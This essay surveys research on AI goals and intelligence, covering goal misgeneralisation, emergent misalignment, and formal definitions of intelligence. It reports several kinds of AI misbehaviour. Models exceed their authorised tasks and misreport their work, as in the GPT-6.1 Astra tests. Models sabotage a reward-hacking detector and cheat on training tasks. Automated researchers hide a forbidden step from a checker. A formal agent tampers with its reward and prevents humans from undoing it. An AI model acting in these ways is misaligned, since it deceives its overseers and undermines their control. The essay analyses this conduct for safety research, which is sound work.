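They can then work backwards to the goal R that the agent seems to pursue, using Bayes' rule:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

A goal R becomes more credible if an agent pursuing it would probably have taken the path we observe. Defining goals this way does not require the network to contain a description of the goal. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose moves and the part that predicted future points had learned different proxies for the coin.

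Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a substitute goal when that goal is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback. They too compare this to evolution, which left people caring mostly about things like food and love because these are much easier to pursue day to day than having many descendants.

More varied training helps. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But the original levels were already varied, since the program drew a new layout for each one. The coin's position did not vary, and that is easy to fix once someone knows it matters. The developers of a general-purpose system would have to guess which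 of the many regularities in its training will stop holding after training.

### Broad changes from narrow training

Language models learn from far more varied data than one video game, so a coincidence as simple as the coin's position is less likely to hold throughout their training. But each training example still fits more than one description of how to behave, and a model may learn a broader one than its developers intended.

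In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they gave the finished model some further training on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, an assistant answered a request for computer code with code that contained security holes, and did not mention them. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending something dangerous to a bored user. The original model gave no such answers.

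A control experiment helps to explain this. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone cannot have caused the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that secretly giving people dangerous code fits both "write insecure code" and "be an assistant that harms people", and that the model partly learned the second, broader description. That description fits poorly when the user asks for insecure code for a harmless reason.

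Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples deliberately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked whether the same thing could happen by accident when a model learns to cheat on its training tasks. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early in a way that the tests count as a pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

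At about the point when the model learned to cheat, its scores worsened on every measure of misalignment the researchers used. In one test, they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, as part of a safety project. It tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings of ordinary conversations. Like the CoinRun agent, it behaved well in the situations its training covered, but some of its misalignment remained in tasks where it took actions.

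Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks worked better. The model kept cheating, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the explanation suggested by the security class, since cheating that someone has allowed is weaker evidence of being an untrustworthy assistant. The experiment shows that reward hacking can cause broader misalignment in realistic training, but not how often it does, because the researchers had taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks where those tricks would work.

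### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work.

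According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved in other ways, becoming better at complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. Persistence and overreach can look alike in training, because a model can finish the job by working around either a broken tool or a missing permission.

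Nobody outside OpenAI has the evidence to say whether this is goal misgeneralisation, with "finish the task" in the place of "move right". It is if training penalised the model for exceeding its authority and the model still did so in new situations, because it then learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. If training never penalised this, the reward was misspecified. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI still has to investigate the cause. The news reports don't include rates for the behaviour, but they do show that a newer and more capable model can be worse aligned than the one before it, and that the developer's tests can catch this before release.

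Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model may overstep its limits even when it understands them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran it in simulated cybersecurity exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and AISI noted that this may have affected its results.

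### Can developers repair the failures?

Further training can both give a model bad habits and remove them. The most extensive recent evidence that it can remove them comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In that study, AI agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten kinds of failure, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

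For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received its scores on three to five safety tests. It could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the tests' own questions. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

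share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on even one test scored zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

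The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the resulting models did better than the original on almost every failure. Variety mattered, as it did in CoinRun. When the agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over.

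The improvements were far from complete. In some comparison runs on sycophancy, for instance, the full set-up closed between 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly due to luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own direction.

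In a separate trial, the researchers asked a somewhat weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score on the automated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The comparison may overstate how well Sonnet 5 did, because it had been optimising directly for that audit.

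All of this depends on having a test for the failure. The agents can only improve a score, so they can't fix a problem that nobody has noticed or that shows up once in a million conversations. The researchers also did not check whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Anthropic's cheating model developed its bad behavior. Some failures may appear only in tasks that last for days, and each experiment on those would take far longer than 30 minutes.

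Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

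*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why success on measured failures may not extend to alignment research as a whole. Much of that research involves vague questions whose answers are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing case that the next model is safe, containing a serious mistake that neither they nor the humans notice. The developers would then believe they had aligned the model when they had not, and this could happen even if none of the systems intended any harm.

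Developers can often reduce a known failure, and they are getting faster at it. This is good evidence against the idea that bad behaviour is permanent once learned. It is much weaker evidence that developers could find a wrong goal that doesn't show up in their tests.

### Do models pursue any goal consistently?

The discussion so far has assumed that a trained system has some goal, whether or not it is the intended one. A model might instead fail in a different way each time, with no goal behind the failures. This would matter to the standard argument, because a system has to keep working towards the same goal to gain power step by step.

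Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

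error-incoherence = variance / error

The measure is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. In the following example, three imaginary models each answer a multiple-choice question, whose correct answer is A, 30 times. The example treats each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and measures squared distances between the lists.

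| The model's 30 answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C every time | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A, B and C ten times each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 50% |
| A 24 times, and B, C and D twice each | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 87% |

The last model is by far the best of the three and also has the highest error-incoherence, which describes the makeup of a model's errors rather than their number.

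Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software problems to fix, and questions designed to reveal unsafe attitudes. They took at least 30 samples per question unless they noted otherwise. For the software problems, they recorded which tests each attempt passed.

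The clearest result is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. This held for every model and type of task tested. When a model failed after long reasoning, it was more likely to fail differently on the next attempt.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though this last trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. In the larger networks, bias shrank much faster than variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

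In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### How much does the "Hot Mess" result show?

Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts were clearly more inconsistent with one another than the shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. They anticipated the objection that difficulty, rather than long reasoning, might explain the inconsistency. Critics have pointed out that models reason for longer on harder questions, and harder questions also lead to more guessing, which makes answers vary.

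Comparing attempts at the same question removes most of the concern about difficulty, but it does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument may support only one answer while longer arguments support several. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in most of them.

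The more serious objection concerns the word "incoherence". In ordinary use, an incoherent agent works against itself or cannot stick to a plan. The study measures only whether a model's errors agree between separate attempts. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. A good player of rock-paper-scissors has to vary their moves, and would look incoherent if someone scored each move against a fixed answer. A system that made very few errors, all of them random, would have an error-incoherence close to 1 and could still carry out a long plan better than any human. The researchers have accepted that the label caused confusion, and have revised their summary to make clear that the term refers only to errors.

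The choice of tasks also limits what the study can show about misaligned goals. To measure bias, the researchers needed questions with known correct answers. On most such questions, a model has nothing to gain from answering wrongly, so a system with a hidden goal might answer all of them correctly. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved no meaningful error in the reward. They would expect such an error to make up a growing share of a model's total error as the model became more capable, because the other sources of error would shrink. They see the study as a reason to worry relatively more about specifying the right objective.

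Some people who expect disaster from misalignment think that a system's skills will carry over to new situations better than its goals will. Such a system should fail as the CoinRun agent did, by competently doing the same wrong thing each time. The language models of 2025 mostly did not fail this way on long tasks, which is still some evidence against this expectation for models of their kind. The result also shows that making a model larger does not by itself make its failures more consistent. But it is weak evidence about much more capable systems, especially because companies are working hard to make their models reliable over long tasks.

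### How hard do models try?

A more direct approach is to give a model a goal and see whether it does its best. The difficulty is that a poor result may come from lack of ability as well as lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by measuring the abilities separately. They define goal-directedness (GD) as

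GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

A model scores 1 for goal-directedness if it fully uses its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm. The model measures blocks well enough to average 18 cm if it takes care, but it actually averages 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allow.

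Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block contained a random error, so a careful model would measure several times and take an average. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes the program changed some of their actions at random or showed them irrelevant Wikipedia passages during these tasks. The researchers tested the component skills separately and used simulations to work out how well each model could have done.

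Most of the models performed below their ability. They measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but a large gap remained between its performance and its ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

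Goal-directedness differed from performance. On one of the building tasks no model was perfect, yet those two models scored very high for goal-directedness because they did nearly as well as their abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something stable about each model. The experiments, run in March and April 2025, are now dated, and they had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's responses. The experiments also tested only the goal in the prompt, and a model that skips a measurement may be serving a goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

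Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid with walls. The model made more wrong moves on larger and more crowded grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on habits such as preferring to go right.

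When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The agent that collected spare keys in Langosco and colleagues' experiments had a similar weakness, but had learned it from scratch in a single game.

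They also trained small networks to read the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The decoded maps were blurred but usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement must be chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is good. The researchers also could not reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, so they have not shown that the decoded map guides those moves.

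### Success at which goal?

These findings complicate the definition of intelligence as success at achieving goals, because someone has to choose which goal to judge a system by. The CoinRun agent's moves worked badly for collecting coins but very well for reaching the end of the level. If its designers judge it by the goal they intended, they will conclude that it is not very intelligent and may miss that it is competently doing something else.

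Even with the right goal, a model may score low because it lacks the skill, has a false picture of its situation, or isn't using the skill it has. Everitt and colleagues showed that this last failure is common enough to measure. It matters for safety because a better prompt or more training might bring out the unused skill, so a test that measures only success can underestimate what a system could do.

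It can also lead people to overestimate how single-minded a system is. Doing well on thousands of separate tasks shows that a model has many skills and will apply them to goals that people set for it, but not that it has a goal of its own or would hold on to one for months. The third step of the standard argument requires a system that pursues a goal with that persistence, whether the goal is its own or comes from its users.

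## What does "intelligence" mean in this argument?

We can predict very little from the claim that AI may become "smarter than us" until we know which abilities it refers to. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, but nobody considers it dangerous. A machine could prove theorems better than every mathematician and still be very bad at persuading a guard to open a door.

Everyday use doesn't settle what "intelligence" means here, because we call people intelligent for knowing a great deal, learning quickly, or choosing wisely what to do with their lives. Many people also assume that anything intelligent must be conscious. These qualities often occur together in a person, but a machine could have some without the others, just as a library holds more knowledge than any scholar but can't learn.

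Intelligence tests for people don't help much either. An IQ score measures a person's performance relative to other people, and the test's designers assume that the answers come from an ordinary human mind. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a computer might earn a respectable IQ score with a collection of special programs for number sequences and shape puzzles, yet be nearly useless at anything else. They wanted a definition for any system, whether a fly, a person or a program.

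### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' and AI researchers' definitions of intelligence had in common. They summarized it this way: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One example is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

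The agent's intelligence is the sum of its results over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
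- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A long irregular string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
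- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose the weights to fit Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation of what we have seen. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but betting on it would seem odd. Under these weights, an agent that bets on simple patterns does better on average.

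V is an expected result, so luck doesn't count as intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes to any of the first twelve gets that note. By the thirteenth, a sensible player has learned to say yes, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes to this one. A dim player who has not spotted the pattern might say no and live. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, given what the player knew.

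### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. A specialist gets full reward in the simplest and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Υ (weighted sum) | | 0.5 | 0.525 |

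The generalist scores slightly higher. A specialist that excelled only in the 3-bit environment would score 0.125. Legg and Hutter likewise give a very low universal intelligence to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, because it can only play chess. A crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would rank above it.

But complexity depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter have to pick a "reference machine", the computer on which they measure the length of programs. Suppose a different machine gives the three environments complexities of 1, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights are now 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops to 0.6 × 11/16, or about 0.41. The specialist now ranks as more intelligent than the generalist, although neither agent has changed.

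Legg and Hutter accept that their measure depends on the choice of reference machine. They note that switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. They expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents, as long as the reference machine is simple, but admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that a sufficiently perverse choice of machine can give almost any ranking of agents.

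An agent that gets more reward than another in every environment has the higher Υ on any machine, because no set of positive weights can reverse its lead. So if "smarter than us" means better than us at everything, the choice of machine makes no difference. The choice can affect the result when each side is better at some things, as with people and current AI systems.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the weights Legg and Hutter give to environments. It welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. A doctor whose data fit two theories of a disease doesn't learn which is true by noticing that one is shorter to write down. But Legg and Hutter cannot simply drop the weights. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, all methods do equally well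 on average when every possible problem counts the same, so the measure can rank methods only because it favours some environments over others.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter reply that they were defining intelligence and that a practical test can approximate the definition. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a prototype test that ran some simple learning programs through a sample of randomly generated environments. Nobody knows how a person would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not do especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

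The measure is also neutral about goals. An environment that rewards an agent for cleaning a river and one that rewards it for poisoning the river carry the same weight if they are equally complex. Consciousness and understanding matter only if they improve performance. A gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care about what a machine can do.

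### Five other definitions

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. This simpler definition keeps Legg and Hutter's idea of success but drops the sum over all environments, so it suits systems with one aim as well as those with many.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is working out what will happen, and steering is choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. For example, a driver might predict that a bridge will be closed, then steer by taking another road to reach the airport on time. Good predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, but they may steer toward quite different outcomes. This definition therefore makes it easy to see how an AI could understand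 the world as well as we do and still pursue different goals.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that definitions of intelligence based on success measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. If two people play a new card game equally well, but one learned it in ten minutes and the other in ten weeks, Chollet's definition favours the quick learner. Legg and Hutter partly agree, since an agent that learns slowly loses reward while it learns. But they exclude computing power from their definition. They say that if a rat could solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the person.

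*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) draws on human psychology to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's mental abilities. Its test covers ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 just under 60, with zero for long-term memory storage. The separate scores show where a model falls short, which the total alone would not.

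Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, given earlier, sets a level of intelligence but gives no way to measure progress towards it. Of the definitions in this group, it comes closest to what the first step of the standard argument requires.

The definitions give quite different verdicts on familiar systems:

| Definition | A chess engine | A 2026 language model | A company | What it implies about goals |
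|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | Very low, because it only plays chess | Much higher, but nobody can calculate it | Counts as an agent if it acts and receives signals | Any computable pattern of rewards will do |
| Russell: success at one's own objectives | High, if its objective is to win | Unclear, because we don't know what its objectives are | High if it achieves its aim, such as profit | The objectives can be anything |
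| Yudkowsky and Soares: prediction and steering | Excellent on the board and absent elsewhere | Broad prediction, less reliable steering over long tasks | Often better than one person at both | Ability to steer doesn't fix the destination |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning skills | Very low, because it cannot pick up another game | Fast on new puzzles, after enormous training | Depends on how fast it can learn a new business | Someone else sets the tasks |
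| Hendrycks and colleagues: human-ability profile | Near zero | High on knowledge, with gaps elsewhere | Doesn't apply, because the yardstick is one adult | None, since the tests cover only abilities |
| Bostrom: far beyond people in almost everything | Superhuman in one domain, so not superintelligent | Superhuman in some domains, so not superintelligent | Beats individuals at some things, but is not superintelligent | The definition leaves goals open |

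Whether AI is "already smarter than us" or "nowhere near us" depends on which definition in the table is used. The last column is more uniform, because a high score doesn't guarantee good goals under any of the definitions. Later sections discuss the objection that the argument switches between two senses of "intelligence", and the proposal to drop the word and ask only what AI systems can do.

### How have Chollet's tests fared?

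Chollet's definition has led to ARC-AGI, a well-known series of tests that let us see how well a measure of this type works in practice. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring works. The reference for each game is the second-best of ten people who had never played it, and the score for a level is

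score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. If it needed 100, it gets 1 per cent, so trying everything at random earns almost nothing.

Scores rose quickly over the following months:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | With the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | no result |
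| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | no result |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | no result |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the Foundation's annual results published by a small technology site. Faisal also reports that the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 solved 91.25 per cent of the tasks, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. The Foundation is already preparing a fourth version of the benchmark that will require new ideas.

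The results count against the view that language models can only repeat what they have memorised. The games were new to the models, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out each game's rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

It is harder to say how much of a score is due to the model itself. A model plays through a "harness", the software that shows it the game and stores its notes. The standard harness that ARC Prize used for GPT-5.6 Sol discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI got the much higher score by keeping the reasoning and summarising older material. Chollet replied that such settings are fair if they are open to all customers and were not developed for the test. He ruled out harnesses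 that contain knowledge about the benchmark. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens. It reports about 99 per cent on the public games with older Claude models, though ARC Prize has not checked this. It would be a mistake to assume that a model tested without its notes will be just as limited in use.

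High scores may also reflect practice at this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's result with its performance on a private set of puzzle games, where it had improved much less. On one game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. These results would be consistent with training on similar games, although nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training contained.

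A narrow system can also do well on ARC puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC puzzles. After about four hours on one chip, it solved roughly 76 per cent of the public tasks in the first version, but only about 17 per cent in the second. Legg and Hutter warned about this problem with IQ tests. A person who does well on such puzzles is probably good at other things, but we cannot assume the same of a machine.

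The tests also cover only part of Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game, but leaves out the huge body of text and practice that the model learned from beforehand. A person who solves a game at first sight has had much less preparation, so by Chollet's standard the person should be more intelligent than a model that solves it in the same number of moves. This distinction may not matter much for an argument about risk, because a system can know chemistry, for example, even if it learned it inefficiently.

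### From a definition to a prediction

Legg and Hutter's definition is mathematical, so it has the advantage over its rivals that one can work out how the highest-scoring agent would behave.

Hutter had already described an agent, AIXI, that has the highest possible Υ by construction. At each turn, it considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each one a probability based on its simplicity and how well it fits everything the agent has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all possible futures. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would have to calculate things that no computer can, but it shows what perfect intelligence would be under this definition.

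Legg and Hutter noticed that if an agent had complete control over its own reward, its best strategy would be to give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to a person taking drugs. They avoided this problem by treating the reward as something that comes from the environment. But a real reward travels through sensors and wires, which a capable agent can also reach.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes an imaginary box that displays a number between 0 and 1, truthfully reporting how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent cannot tell from its past rewards whether it is being rewarded for the number on the box or the number the camera sees, because the two have always matched. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front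 of the camera.

A rough calculation shows why the agent would try the paper. Suppose it expects 1,000 more readings and can get a reward of 0.6 on each by doing useful work. If the camera hypothesis is right, using the paper gets it 1 each time, a gain of 0.4 × 1,000 = 400. If the box hypothesis is right, the agent wastes one reading and loses 0.6. Even at a probability of only 1 per cent for the camera hypothesis, the expected gain from trying the paper is 0.01 × 400 − 0.99 × 0.6, or about 3.4. The gain is positive at any probability above about 0.15 per cent. The experiment then succeeds, because the camera does control the reward.

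From then on the agent needs the paper to stay where it is, whether or not the world is going well, so it has reason to stop people from taking the paper down. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that, under two assumptions, such an agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave us too little to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

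### Do the assumptions hold?

The argument rests on six assumptions. The first four lead to the claim that the agent would interfere with its reward, and the last two to the claim that people would lose the resulting conflict:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its world works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of finding things out, and acts on them.
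3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the camera hypothesis costs little, whichever hypothesis is true.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that, if nothing rules out a way to secure its reward, it can probably find one.
6. It will probably beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first two conditions are almost part of what "advanced" means, but today's systems don't always meet them. For example, the models in the block-building experiments often skipped useful measurements that took little effort.

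The third assumption is safe to make for AIXI, because the hypothesis "the reward is what the camera sees" is at least as simple as the alternative. For a neural network, whether the assumption holds depends on training. The CoinRun agent could have learned that coins produced the reward, but it mostly learned to run right instead.

Developers can try to make the fourth false by ensuring that the agent would lose a lot of reward by experimenting. If they would notice the paper at once and switch the agent off for good, it would lose up to 600 in reward from a trial instead of 0.6. That would deter the agent for as long as it expected them to notice, but it would also give the agent a reason to wait until they couldn't. The protection therefore depends on how well people can watch a system that may be cleverer than they are.

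A program that can only choose chess moves does not satisfy the fifth assumption. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* makes this point about restricted systems, but adds that internet access could make many complex actions possible. Many of today's agents have that access. The sixth assumption is plausible in a game like chess or Go when one player is clearly better than the other. But people facing an AI would not be playing a single game with fixed rules, and they control the off switch at the start.

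The biggest doubt is whether real systems pursue reward, as the formal agent does by definition. The notes to Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* include this question. A language model trained with reward need not pursue it once training is finished. In ordinary use the model receives no reward, so there may be no signal for it to intercept. On the other hand, the way GPT-5.6 Sol went after hidden tests and answers looks a lot like tampering with the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues have a strong case about agents that keep planning for future reward while people use them, but their result is much weaker as a forecast for every system trained with reinforcement learning.

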